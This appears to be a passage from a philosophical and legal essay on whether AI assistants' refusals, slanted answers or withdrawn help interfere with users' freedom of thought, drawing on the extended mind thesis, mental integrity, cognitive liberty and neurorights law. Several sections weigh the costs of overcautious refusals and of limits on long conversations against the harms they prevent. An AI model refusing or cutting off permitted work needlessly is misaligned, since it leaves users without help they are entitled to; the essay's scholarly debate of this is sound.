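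They asked the model twenty questions about Clark's work, with and without the store. When they asked "Who is Otto?" without the store, the model described the Germanic origins of the name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without the store. Much of the store's content was evidently in the model already, but they thought a duplicate can still be an extension, just as someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in their head but uses paper is still thinking with the paper.

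Digital Andy failed for another reason, according to the lead author. Otto reaches for his own notebook, but in Digital Andy the app consults the store and the model only receives the result. The three authors did not all agree on how much this difference matters.

A common answer to complaints about refusals is that users can think for themselves or look elsewhere. If Smart and colleagues are right about duplication, having an alternative doesn't show that the assistant was outside the user's thinking, though it does make the loss smaller. The point about who starts the process supports counting an ordinary chatbot as part of the user's thinking, since the user decides when to consult it. It gives less support when the user hands a task to an assistant that searches on its own initiative and returns a finished result, because the user may not be doing the thinking at all, either inside or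 outside the head.

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that much AI is part of non-autonomous systems that people use as cognitive tools. If the extended mind thesis is true, they argue, what these tools contribute can become as essential to a person's cognition as the brain. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, they describe such extenders as tightly coupled to the user, which would exclude casual use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers their category to Clark and Chalmers's because it does not require automatic trust. The category also allows for dangers that a notebook doesn't pose. Users may lose their own abilities, become dependent, or be manipulated through the tool.

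In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo considers the extreme case, in which AI has every skill that people have. He objects to the habit of describing this as machines replacing people, and looks instead at what people could do with intensive assistance. But an assistant that can do everything its user can do is hard to describe as merely part of the user.

### Tearing out a page and declining to print one

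Clark and Chalmers ended by suggesting that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. Without defending the extended mind thesis, Tesink and colleagues worked out what it would mean for mental integrity, roughly a right against interference with one's mind without consent. Their paper is mainly about the moral right, though Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees mental integrity, without defining it.

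Suppose someone tears the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook. If the notebook is part of his belief about where the museum is, this is the same kind of act as altering the circuits in Inga's brain that hold the address. Tesink and colleagues conclude that it could infringe his right to mental integrity. Blitz and others have drawn legal conclusions from the same premise.

Their article discusses the real case of a woman known as Patient R. Surgeons had implanted a device that detected epileptic activity in her brain and warned her of seizures. She came to feel able to act in new ways, and these abilities seemed inseparable from the device. After several years the manufacturer, short of money, forced her to have it removed, and she suffered lasting emotional harm. Even if the mind stops at the brain, removing the device might have infringed her mental integrity because of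 the distress it caused. But if the device had become part of her mind, the removal was itself the infringement, and the distress made it worse.

Not everyone who accepts the thesis accepts this moral conclusion. Tesink and colleagues report that Tom Buller considers the body the morally relevant boundary of a person, even if the mind extends past it. Joseph DeMarco and Paul Ford deny that damage to a tool is morally equal to damage to a brain, partly because tools can be replaced and partly because consciousness remains internal. The conclusion also has broad implications. Tesink and colleagues argue that prison could infringe mental integrity simply by separating people from their phones and familiar surroundings. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, warns that redefining mental and personal integrity to fit the thesis could treat different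 things as alike.

Suppose that Otto's notebooks come with printed reference pages, and the maker declines to print any about poisons. In Tesink and colleagues' clearest case of interference, somebody intentionally alters a person's mental states by physically altering what those states consist of. The maker has altered nothing of Otto's, so Otto still believes everything he believed before. His position is like Inga's would be if a teacher refused to teach her chemistry. An assistant's refusal to supply new material is usually like the maker's, and request D, for instructions for a biological weapon, is a plain example. Such a refusal removes nothing from the user's mind, even if the extended mind thesis is entirely true.

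The comparison counts more strongly against the maker if the restriction affects what Otto has already written. Locking some of the entries in his notebook would affect him much as tearing out a page would. An assistant comes close to this if it refuses to reopen or discuss notes that the user saved in it. A similar problem arises when the assistant helps the user think rather than storing information. The person in request C might have spent months working out with an assistant how they feel about their life, until a new rule diverts every such conversation to a help line. If those conversations had become part of the person's thinking, the company has removed a working part of it, as Patient R's manufacturer did. Unlike someone who tears a page from Otto's notebook, however, the company may not have intended any effect on the person's mind.

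An argument from reliance does not count against every restriction, however, because an object can be part of someone's mind only if it is reliably available. An assistant that has always refused to discuss a subject was never available on that subject, so its refusals cannot take away part of the user's mind. The objection therefore does not apply to a consistent restriction that was in place from the start, though it may still apply to a new or erratic one. Companies could avoid the objection by restricting their assistants widely from the start, which may seem too convenient. But most people would see the same difference in Patient R's case, where declining to give her the device in the first place would have been a very different act from making her give it up.

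### If assistants are only scaffolding

Even if Rupert is right and an assistant is only scaffolding for thought, not part of it, some of the moral argument still stands. Levy (2011), in *Neuroethics and the extended mind*, sets out a strong and a weak form of an ethical parity principle. In the strong form, altering the external props people think with is morally on a par with altering their brains, other things being equal, because the mind extends into those props. The weak form doesn't assume that the mind extends beyond the brain. If it is wrong to alter someone's brain because this leaves them less able to reason, it is wrong for the same reason to alter their surroundings with the same result.

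Whether an assistant is part of its user's mind or scaffolding for it affects what the user has to prove. Tesink and colleagues note that, on the extended view, there might be less need to show that removing a device changed someone's mental life, since the removal would already be an interference. If assistants are scaffolding, a user who complains about a refusal has to show what it did to their thinking. Bye and Kuhlmann mainly question whether institutions have earned the authority to treat close engagement with AI as a user's error, but they also argue that even if assistants are scaffolding, anyone who systematically disrupts an active reasoning environment owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

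How much a user loses when an assistant refuses a request depends largely on how easily they can get the help elsewhere. A student can put the same question to another assistant within a minute and loses very little. A writer whose assistant holds two years of drafts and discussion can't switch so quickly, and a sudden change of rules may set back their work for weeks. A provider can do the most harm to the users who rely most on its assistant when it changes that assistant, even if the assistant was never part of their minds.

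## Is a refusal an interference with thought?

A user who argues that an assistant's refusal violated the absolute right to freedom of thought must show that the conversation was thought in the legal sense and that the refusal interfered with it. Scholars have written a good deal about the first point but much less about the second.

### Diaries, searches and thinking aloud

In *The Autonomous Mind*, McCarthy-Jones (2019) made the boldest proposal, arguing that diaries, notebooks and many internet searches are thought and should have absolute protection. At present a diary has only the qualified protection of the right to privacy. He applied Clark and Chalmers's conditions for extended belief to search engines. Many people consult Google whenever a question comes up, can reach it at once on a phone, and believe the sources it leads them to.

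McCarthy-Jones's later writing includes assistants but is more cautious. In *Your mind needs you!* (2025), he writes that some conversations with ChatGPT are arguably a form of thinking, but that people can't claim everything they do online as thought. His model is Winston Smith in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who thinks by writing in a forbidden diary.

In *What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?*, McCarthy-Jones and the philosopher Joel Walmsley (2025) divide thinking outside the head into two types. "Extended thought" is thinking that people carry out through something like a diary or, in some circumstances, an internet search. "Thoughtspeech" is speaking with others to think aloud together. Extended thought would receive absolute protection only when it serves self-government, and thoughtspeech only when it serves truth-seeking. A diary in which someone decides how to vote might therefore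 qualify, while a shopping list probably would not.

*Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind* (Blitz, 2010) is mainly about whether American officials may restrict medication and neurofeedback devices that people use to overcome shyness or concentrate better. Blitz argued that the Constitution leaves individuals a general power over their own minds, and that changing one's thinking biologically is one form of that power. He defends a person's use of a tool, which is much closer to what a refused user wants than McCarthy-Jones's main aim of stopping others from reading or altering a person's thoughts.

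A conversation with an assistant could fit either of McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley's types. Using an assistant to keep notes or work through a draft resembles using the diary. Arguing with one is more like thoughtspeech, although it is unclear whether a program counts as one of the "others" with whom people think aloud. McCarthy-Jones wants to protect thoughtspeech because groups often reason better than individuals, especially when their members hold different views and argue in good faith. An assistant can supply an opposing view on request, so this reason partly applies even if the assistant is not a person.

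It matters whether talking to an assistant is more like talking to a partner or writing in a diary, because a partner is free to stop talking. Protecting thoughtspeech would stop a third party from silencing people who want to think aloud together, but it would not oblige anyone to take part. If the assistant is a partner, the student in request A has little ground for complaint when the developer declines to supply the case for a repugnant view. The user in request B has a much stronger complaint if a government forbids the assistant to write the satirical poem. Users who want to complain about a developer's own refusals have to argue that the assistant is more like their diary.

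Most of McCarthy-Jones's examples, however, are about the state reading what people write. *The state can read your mind*, for example, discusses the UK's Technology Secretary, who had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations in 2025. It argues that the state should be no more able to read "genuinely exploratory and unfinished" typing than to reach inside someone's mind. One can accept this and still think that an assistant may decline to answer, since a right to keep the courts from reading a diary does not include a right to help with writing it.

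### A refusal under the four attributes

Complaints about refusals cover several different things. In a bare refusal, the assistant openly declines. In a misleading refusal, it hides the reason, for example by claiming that no information exists. A slanted answer looks like help but omits or distorts one side. Withdrawal takes away help that someone already relies on. Shaheed's four attributes of freedom of thought apply quite differently to these cases.

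A bare refusal does not breach the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, because the user does not have to disclose anything. An assistant comes closer to a breach if it will help only after the user explains why they want to know. The user can normally keep quiet and go without the answer, but McCarthy-Jones sees an element of coercion when people feel they must surrender their data to get a service they need. Fear of exposure can also change what people ask. He cites a study by Marthews and Tucker, which found that searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by 10 percent after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance in June 2013. Users who suspect that a company reports refused requests may also stop asking, although the suspected reporting deters them rather than the refusal.

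A refusal punishes someone for their thoughts only if those thoughts are the reason for it. In *Freedom of Thought and the Structure of American Constitutional Rights*, Blitz (2021) imagines a government that shares certain historical information only with people who can prove that they hold approved views. An assistant would do something similar if it answered request A for a student who claimed to despise the view but refused a student who admitted to being half persuaded. But refusing request D, for instructions for a biological weapon, doesn't punish anyone for an opinion if the assistant refuses everyone who makes it, whatever they believe.

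Small penalties might still shape what people think about. McCarthy-Jones describes a 1956 experiment in which Eriksen and Kuethe gave participants a list of 15 words, asked them to say what word came to mind for each, and shocked them for five of their responses. When the researchers repeated the task without electric shocks, participants gave those responses less often, and some did not realise the shocks were the reason. A polite refusal is far milder than a shock, so the experiment shows at most that people can learn to avoid a subject without deciding to.

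The kind of refusal matters most for the third attribute, protection from impermissible alteration. On Carter's test, someone violates another person's freedom of thought by causing them to acquire a belief or desire that is not autonomous, or by bypassing their faculties to remove or block an autonomous one. A belief is not autonomous if the person's faculties played no proper part in acquiring it and the person cannot easily give it up. Carter does not claim that this test covers every violation.

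A bare refusal doesn't meet this test. The only belief it gives the user is that the assistant will not help, which is true. In a footnote, Carter mentions a comparable case in which someone takes away a mathematician's pencil and paper, so she never discovers a result and never comes to believe it. He describes this as an indirect way to regulate thought and does not include it among his types of manipulation.

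A misleading refusal is more serious than a bare one, which is fairly harmless mainly because the user knows to look elsewhere. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant to present the case in request A, and the assistant tells the student that no serious thinker has ever defended the view. The student now has a false belief about the debate and no reason to look further. Shaheed would consider concealment, among other factors, in doubtful cases. The lie may still fall short of Carter's test, since the student could correct the false belief with an afternoon in a library.

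A slanted answer can do more damage than a refusal. If the assistant presents a weak argument as the strongest one, the student will refute it easily and conclude that there were never any good arguments for the view. Judged by this attribute alone, replacing flat refusals with partial answers is an improvement only if assistants say what they have left out.

Unequal power makes such influence worse. In *Larissis and Others v. Greece*, which McCarthy-Jones discusses, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of officers who had tried to convert soldiers of lower rank, because the army's hierarchy made their influence improper. Unlike a soldier addressed by an officer, a chatbot user can end the conversation. However, someone who learns most of what they know about a subject from one assistant will find it hard to notice a slant in its answers.

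Withdrawal comes closest to Carter's examples. In one, an update to Otto's memory implant deletes entries that an algorithm classifies as clutter, and Otto is not told how it selects them. In another, a device that connects ideas for Otto accidentally blocks insights he would have had without it. Carter counts both as violations, although nobody intended the second. On Carter's view, a provider could not defend a harmful update by citing good intentions.

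Deleting a user's saved notes would resemble the first example if the notes count as beliefs. If the assistant only stops discussing a subject, it removes a way of thinking but doesn't change the user's beliefs. Carter leaves open whether interfering with someone's faculties without changing any particular belief could also violate the right. McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley would use the "trust and glue" criteria to help judge alterations of extended thought. These concern roughly how much a person trusts a tool and can rely on having it. By these criteria, withdrawing help from a long-standing user would presumably be more serious than refusing a newcomer.

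Merely withholding help could breach only the last of the four attributes, an enabling environment for thought. McCarthy-Jones claims that governments have a duty to give citizens "tools and time for thought", and an assistant is plausibly such a tool. But a state could fulfil this general duty without ensuring that assistants answer every question, just as it can provide a good public library that lacks some books.

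More help does not always make thought freer. McCarthy-Jones would like people to be able to take a five-minute pause before they reply to a post, buy something or go on to the next video, so they can consider whether they really want to. A refusal might have a similar effect if it leads someone to reason for themselves. He wants such pauses to be optional, though, because using technology to force people to think freely would seem contradictory.

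### The user can still think

The simplest objection to calling a refusal an interference is that the user can still think about whatever they asked. Blitz gives this objection a legal basis by distinguishing voluntary mind modification, the use of technology to alter one's own thinking, from mental integrity and mental privacy. A complaint about a bare refusal is closest to mind modification, where the case for absolute protection is weakest. A ban on one drug or device still leaves a person books, conversation and other tools, whereas compelled brain surgery overrides their control of their own mind. Even Bublitz, who argues for a strong right to freedom of thought, says its absolute protection cannot include a right to reconfigure oneself.

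Blitz also argues from history that courts might protect the mind by restoring freedoms that technology has eroded. In 2001, the US Supreme Court did this for the home when it held that police need a warrant to point an infrared imager at a house from the street. The ruling restored in law the privacy that walls had once provided. But a limit on a new tool for enhancing thought takes away nothing that people have long had. By this reasoning, a user whose request is refused is in the same position as everyone was before assistants existed.

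Blitz concedes that banning a device might leave someone with the same mental capacities as if the state had surgically removed one. The objection therefore has to rest on what the person was entitled to, not on what happens to their thinking. For example, Carter's mathematician can complain if someone takes her pencil, but not if a stranger declines to lend her one.

That distinction becomes less clear once someone depends on the tool, as Patient R did on the implant that warned her of seizures. Blitz warns that if courts only restore old freedoms, they could write a twentieth-century understanding of autonomy into law, even though people may come to need new tools to live autonomously. This reply is strongest against withdrawing a tool that someone already relies on. But dependence can't be all that matters, because someone making request C for the first time may need the conversation as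 much as a long-standing user does.

Defenders of the user can also argue that scale matters, because a developer's rule can end a conversation for all of its users, while a friend who won't discuss something ends only one. In the Nautilus interview *Who Controls Your Thoughts?*, McCarthy-Jones repeats a colleague's claim that Brasília's planners tried to avoid street corners because people could gather and think together there. Such a city gives people fewer chances to develop ideas together, even though it forbids no thoughts. Scale is therefore a good reason to worry about public debate when a few companies decide what assistants will discuss. It adds less to an individual's complaint, because a refusal hardly interferes more with one person's thinking when a million others receive it too.

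A lack of alternatives matters more to the individual. The user in request B may live in a country where the state controls the press and watches the libraries, so that an assistant was the last place to try out a joke about the ruler. But the same argument also helps the user in request D. Refusing to explain how to build a biological weapon prevents harm only if the person can't easily get the explanation elsewhere. If a lack of alternatives made a refusal a violation, the law would forbid this refusal in the cases where it does the most good.

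Dependence, scale and alternatives are all matters of degree, but an absolute right applies in full whenever it applies at all. A court that relied on these replies could therefore have to protect every dependent user who lacks alternatives, whatever they had asked for.

### If every conversation were protected

If a court held that every conversation with an assistant is thought and that every refusal interferes with it, no government could require an assistant to refuse request D, however many lives were at stake. If states must also protect people's thinking from companies, they would then have to stop developers from choosing to refuse the request.

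Similar problems arise beyond AI assistants. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, the full appeals court reasoned that all regulation of conduct indirectly affects thought, so the government could regulate very little if more than "pure thought" were protected. Shaheed notes that absolute protection for diaries or search histories would complicate the work of the justice system. Blitz imagines criminals who switch from phone and e-mail, which police can monitor with a warrant, to brain-computer interfaces. He doubts that freedom of thought should protect their plans absolutely.

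An absolute right for one person can also reduce the freedom of others. Crutchfield argues in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* that protecting one person's cognitive liberty undermines other people's ability to use their own. For instance, listeners could try to silence speakers they accuse of manipulating their thoughts. McCarthy-Jones also raises this risk in the Nautilus interview.

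Protecting request D would probably hurt the users in A and B as well. Blitz discusses an argument by the legal scholar James Weinstein about a scientist who invokes free speech to publish instructions for producing a biological weapon. Many people would want the government to have some leeway to stop the scientist. But if the instructions have the same protection as political debate, any leeway that courts allow could spread to political debate. Judges might avoid this by hardly ever applying the right, which would also leave the student and the satirist with little protection. Anthony Amsterdam warned that judges would respond this way if protection against police searches were all or nothing.

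How strongly one should resist this conclusion depends on why the law protects thought absolutely. McCarthy-Jones distinguishes an "argument from impotence", that thoughts inside the head cannot directly harm others, from an "argument from importance", that thought is too vital to limit even if it does cause harm. The first does not support absolute protection for request D, because working instructions for a weapon can help someone hurt people. The second might, but society would then have to accept the danger. McCarthy-Jones wrote in 2019 that allowing freedom of thought means accepting "a degree of risk", but few people who agree with him would accept the risk of an engineered epidemic so that an assistant can answer every question.

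### Ways to limit the right

A narrower definition of thought could avoid these results. McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley's conditions would exclude request D if the user wants to build the weapon, since that is neither self-government nor truth-seeking. But a user who asks out of curiosity is seeking the truth, and may send the same message. To tell the two users apart, a company or court would have to find out what they were thinking, which is the kind of inquiry that freedom of thought is supposed to prevent.

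McCarthy-Jones suggests asking whether the typing was exploratory and unfinished. This test is more practical because the request itself provides some evidence. The people in requests A and C are probably still working something out, while the person in D wants a finished set of instructions. The test is less helpful with B, where the user wants a finished poem, and a patient attacker could get around it by asking a hundred exploratory questions. Ligthart's moderate view mainly covers convictions that have a major impact on how a person lives, so it would probably include much of what is at stake in A and B. It would not exclude every technical question, though, because the drafters also wanted to protect scientific views.

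The law could instead protect these conversations against intrusion and punishment without giving users a right to the assistant's help. The state could not punish the student for making request A or force the developer to hand over the conversation, but the developer could still decline the request. This fits the view of Ligthart and colleagues that only the duty not to interfere is absolute, and it allows an assistant to refuse request D. However, it offers little to the user in B if the state orders the refusal, because that user would have to rely on the qualified right to freedom of expression. The protection might also be too broad, because if it were absolute, even police with a warrant could not read the messages of someone who had spent weeks asking how to make a weapon.

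Blitz would make the protection stronger against some interferences than others. He borrows an image from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compared a right to a suit of armour that covers the whole body but stops rocks and not artillery. Freedom of thought could likewise cover a great deal without protecting all of it absolutely. Almost nothing could justify forcibly altering someone's mind, which would fall at the core of the right. Limits on tools for thinking would usually fall at the periphery, where the government would need a legitimate reason and might have to choose the means that leaves people most free to direct their own minds.

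The government's motive can move a case towards the core. Blitz's example is a state that restricts cognitive enhancement to stop people from evaluating its policies critically. A state that orders an assistant to refuse the poem in request B has a similar aim. A law against answering request D would be meant to protect safety and would easily survive a legal challenge. The outcome for request A would depend on whether the government feared a concrete harm or just wanted fewer people to hold the view.

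Grading handles the four requests best of these approaches, but it fits some legal systems better than others. American courts already apply different levels of scrutiny to different limits on speech. The International Covenant has no clause that permits limits on thought, so lawyers would have to treat the periphery as a matter of expression or privacy, and most refusals would probably fall under those rights anyway. Shaheed observes that the American Convention on Human Rights, which combines thought and expression, seems to allow limits on both. Even in the United States, the details are unsettled. Lawrence (2025), in a piece published by the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes five questions for research into which state interests could justify regulating protected cognitive activity.

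Motive is also easy to disguise. A government that dislikes satire can say that the poem in request B threatens public order. Blitz would therefore expect a plausible account of how a restriction protects health or safety, and such an account is hard to imagine for a poem the user may never show to anyone.

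## What do cognitive liberty and neurorights add?

The traditional right to freedom of thought mostly forbids interfering with people's minds, so it offers little to a user who wants an assistant's help. Cognitive liberty looks more promising because it began as a defence of people who wanted to alter their own minds with drugs. Around 2000, the lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the scholar Wrye Sententia, who ran the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California, argued that a government that bans psychedelics is deciding which states of consciousness its citizens may enter. They applied the same principle to forced medication. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), their centre told the Supreme Court that medicating a defendant against his will to make him fit for trial would violate his freedom of thought. The Court allowed such medication, but only under strict conditions.

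In 2004, Sententia extended the idea to brain technology and stated it as two principles. Nobody should be forced to use a drug or technology that acts directly on the brain, as long as their behaviour does not endanger others. Nobody should be punished for using one to enhance their mind, as long as they do not go on to harm anyone.

Bublitz developed cognitive liberty into a legal concept. In 2013, he distinguished three dimensions of it: the freedom to choose whether and how to change one's own mind, protection from other people's interventions, and an obligation to promote cognitive liberty. A year later, he and Reinhard Merkel proposed that criminal law punish serious interventions in another person's mind, much as it punishes injuries to the body.

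In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights for an age of neurotechnology:

- cognitive liberty, which they treated as a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology;
- mental privacy, which protects information about the brain from unauthorised access;
- mental integrity, which protects people from harmful manipulation of their brain activity;
- psychological continuity, which protects a person's sense of identity from changes that others make without consent.

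All four rights protect people from what others might do to them. Ienca and Andorno deliberately set aside the freedom to alter one's own mind, which had been half of Sententia's idea. Farahany later restored it in her account of cognitive liberty. A separate campaign led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste listed "fair access to mental augmentation" as a neuroright. Of these proposals, Yuste's comes closest to a right to an assistant's help, but it is about who gets a technology, so a developer could satisfy it by offering everyone the same assistant with the same refusals.

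### Permission to use a tool

Protection from interference gives a user grounds to complain about a slanted answer or a product designed to be hard to stop using. It does not cover a simple refusal to help, because a refusal does not interfere with the user's mind. Anyone claiming a right to an assistant's help therefore has to rely on the freedom to alter one's own mind, which might not impose a duty on anyone else.

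Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that cognitive liberty cannot be a new human right because it is a privilege, and legal protections do not suit privileges well. The terms come from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a claim if someone else owes them a duty, and a privilege if they do no wrong by acting. For example, anyone may look for a free seat on a train, but other passengers don't have to leave one empty. On this view, a user may ask an assistant for help, but the developer has no duty to provide it.

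The freedom to alter one's own mind could still include a claim that others not interfere. *Thinking What We Want*, a 2026 chapter by Dore-Horgan and Douglas, defends such a moral right. They imagine a man who has quit smoking but thinks about cigarettes whenever he smells smoke, and a woman with intrusive memories of a mugging. Both want more control over their thoughts. Dore-Horgan and Douglas argue that people have a right to acquire control over something if it is personal to them and they have a powerful interest in controlling it. This is why most people think others should not stop someone from using contraception. What goes on in a person's mind is at least as personal, and it greatly affects their wellbeing.

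The right covers psychological techniques as well as drugs and devices, so it could plausibly cover some conversations with an assistant. The person in request C, who wants to talk through thoughts of suicide, may be trying to gain some control over them. If a government banned every assistant from having that conversation, it would thwart the attempt. A developer that declines to offer the conversation does not thwart it, provided the developer doesn't stop the person from finding help elsewhere. Dore-Horgan and Douglas leave open whether anyone has to fund or provide the means of mental control, although they expect many people to feel that somebody should help in cases like these.

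Dore-Horgan and Douglas also think that the right does not extend, at least in many cases, to control that someone would use in breach of a moral duty. One of their characters, Iris, notices that her contempt for Black people is weakening because she gets on well with her Black colleagues, and she wants a pill that will restore it. Another wants to train his brain to resist evidence of climate change. Dore-Horgan and Douglas think it is permissible to stop both characters, and as evidence they point out that nobody would seem to owe either one an apology for stopping them. They would still tolerate the racist thoughts that Iris already has, since she may not be able to help having them and changing them directly would be more intrusive than withholding a pill.

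This limit easily excludes request D (instructions for a biological weapon) if the user means to build one. It might also exclude request A if a student makes it to strengthen a hateful conviction. But Dore-Horgan and Douglas assume overwhelming evidence of how Iris will use the pill, and a developer rarely has such evidence about a student who asks for an argument. They also accept that the law may have other reasons to protect access to false or hateful speech, such as the value of open discussion. Without those other reasons, a government could abuse their limit by deciding that dissidents have a duty not to hold their beliefs.

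The freedom to alter one's own mind therefore helps a user most when a third party, usually the state, interferes with a developer that is willing to help them. It is of very little use against an unwilling developer. Only Bublitz's third dimension, the obligation to promote cognitive liberty, could require anyone to supply a tool, and it would need much more detail before a court could decide which tool or which answers must be provided.

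### What has become law

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's lives and their physical and mental integrity, and requires the legislature to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The first requirement is broad enough to cover a chatbot that damages someone's mental health. The second concerns the brain itself, as did the case that made the amendment famous.

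That case began when Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain. Its American maker, Emotiv, stored his recordings, but he could not export them without paying for a licence. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The judgment protects people from companies that collect information from their brains. It doesn't concern software that only exchanges text with users, and it doesn't give anyone a right to use a device.

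American states have concentrated on data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on it in 2025. None of these laws covers a chatbot's refusals. California's definition includes information from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. So a company that infers from someone's messages that they are depressed is not handling neural data under that definition, although other privacy rules may apply. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system.

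The broadest standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It is not binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests it could become a starting point for legislation, as UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly was for the EU's AI Act. According to UN News (2025), its principle of freedom of thought means that people keep control over their mind and body. Inside Privacy writes that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it.

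A guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions defines neurotechnologies as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. Its examples are headbands that measure brain activity and implants that stimulate the brain. A chatbot on a phone is not neurotechnology in the sense these examples suggest, although the definition, read literally, would include chatbots and even novels.

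The Recommendation's rules on data go further, covering non-neural data that can reveal a person's mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and the skin's electrical conductance. Ienca, Farahany and Patrick Magee had argued for a similar category, "cognitive biometric data", in 2024. All of the guide's examples are bodily signals, but there is a good case for including long conversations with an assistant, which can reveal far more about someone's state of mind than their pulse does. The Recommendation also asks states to protect children from compulsive use of digital recreational platforms, which may not measure brain activity at all.

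The Recommendation even says states should prioritise fair access to reliable neurotechnology, especially for health. Someone who needs a brain implant could cite this in a political argument, but it doesn't give them an enforceable claim. Applying it to an AI assistant would be hard to justify.

Some lawyers want the law to treat chatbots more like brain devices. MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target* discusses chatbots and social networks as "quasi-neurotechnologies", because they can affect or manipulate users' thoughts through interaction. It argues that they engage both the absolute right to freedom of thought and the right to mental integrity, which is not absolute. If legislators accepted this, they would probably restrict assistants more heavily. Neurorights may not make assistants more forthcoming, since nearly all of these rules limit what technology may do to people.

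### Does anyone need new rights?

In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the barrister Susie Alegre describes cognitive liberty and mental self-determination as practical developments of freedom of thought. "There is no need to design new rights", she writes. She thinks people need clearer guidance on the old right and detailed rules to protect it, including rules for private companies. Since freedom of thought is already absolute, a separate right with a new name might well be weaker.

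Bublitz had done much to develop the idea of cognitive liberty, but in 2022 he attacked the campaign for neurorights. He argued that Yuste's proposals treated the brain as special without good reason and would promote rights inflation, in which a growing list of human rights makes each of them count for less. Like Alegre, he wanted courts and scholars to develop existing rights instead.

Aas reports that Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel have similar doubts about a right to mental integrity. They think it is superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain what is wrong with the worst cases, and too demanding, because people constantly influence and interpret each other's minds. Aas replies by comparing mental integrity with other integrity rights, such as those that protect bodies, territory and data. The comparison helps because a right to bodily integrity doesn't forbid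 every tap on the shoulder. A right to mental integrity could likewise allow ordinary influence, though ordinary influence is much harder to define than ordinary touch.

Supporters of new rights answer that the old ones leave gaps. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) point out that many states protect the body against significant interference without consent, and argue for equivalent protection for the mind. In English law, touching someone without consent can lead to liability even if it causes no injury, but no equally general rule protects the mind. Ienca and Andorno anticipated the charge of rights inflation, arguing that a new human right should protect something very important from a serious threat without placing unreasonable burdens on those who must respect it.

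The *Emotiv* case partly supports the critics. Girardi wanted a company to stop keeping his data, and a well-enforced privacy law could have given him that without mentioning the brain. Still, the amendment may have encouraged the judges to take the complaint seriously, and courts had issued very few judgments on freedom of thought in the preceding decades.

Alegre's argument works well for protection from interference, which overlaps heavily with freedom of thought, but less well for the freedom to alter one's own mind. Almost nobody thinks the drafters of the Covenant meant to guarantee access to psychedelics or brain stimulation, so a right to use them would be new in substance, whatever it was called. There is also a good reason to keep such a right separate from freedom of thought, which allows no limits. Governments will insist on regulating drugs and medical devices, and courts will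 let them. If the right to use them were part of freedom of thought, judges would have to accept some limits on freedom of thought, and they might then accept limits on its core as well.

### Limits on long conversations

Bye and Kuhlmann apply cognitive liberty to chatbots. They object to measures that discourage long or emotionally involved conversations, including reminders to take a break, instructions that tell a model to discourage emotional reliance, and recent laws on companion chatbots. In their view, these measures assume that users are confused about what they are talking to, when many know it is a program. They are especially concerned about neurodivergent users, some of whom find it easier to think when they don't have to monitor faces or guess at implied meanings. They add that without AI, some isolated people would have no one to talk to.

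Bye and Kuhlmann start from the extended mind thesis and the cautious claim that an assistant may, under some conditions, take part in its user's thinking. If it does, limiting the assistant changes the conditions under which that person thinks, so they conclude that the limit acts on the person as well as the product. For users who rely on an assistant in this way, they call such limits "interventions in cognition". They define cognitive liberty as mental self-determination, control over one's own cognitive processes and non-interference with how one thinks, so these interventions infringe it. Institutions have no settled way to tell a helpful aid from a harmful dependency, so they have to justify a limit rather than assume that the user loses nothing by it.

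The argument is weakest where it moves from the conditions of thinking to thinking itself. A library that closes on Sundays changes the conditions in which its readers think, and it may owe them an explanation, but few people would say that it intervenes in their cognition. Some of the limits also exist partly because of cost. Bye and Kuhlmann explain that a chatbot reprocesses the earlier conversation at every turn, so long exchanges are slower and more expensive to run. If every usage cap infringed cognitive liberty, users would have a right to cheap, uninterrupted service, which is much more than Boire or Sententia asked for.

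Their definition of cognitive liberty also makes the complaint look stronger than it is. "Non-interference" suggests that someone has acted on the user's mind, as in forced medication, but a user who loses a long conversation has mostly lost a means of thinking. The user therefore has to rely on the freedom to choose such means, which is less established. As with a refusal, that freedom gives the user a better case against a state that bans long conversations than against a company that stops offering them.

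The argument about justification is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on calling a chatbot part of anyone's mind. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that institutions carefully count the harm of letting users become too attached, but seldom the harm of cutting off a conversation that was helping. A company that sets one rule for millions of people should consider both. Weighing both harms could still favour the limit, if it prevents serious harm and burdens most users very little. For example, a break reminder that users can dismiss would be easy to defend.

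Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that users are often uniquely placed to say whether a conversation is helping them. That is true of many users, but people's own accounts are least reliable when they are dependent, because they can sincerely value something that is harming them. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some harms are real and that crisis intervention can be appropriate. They also call for long-term studies comparing chatbots that maintain continuity with those that don't, so they recognise that some evidence is still missing.

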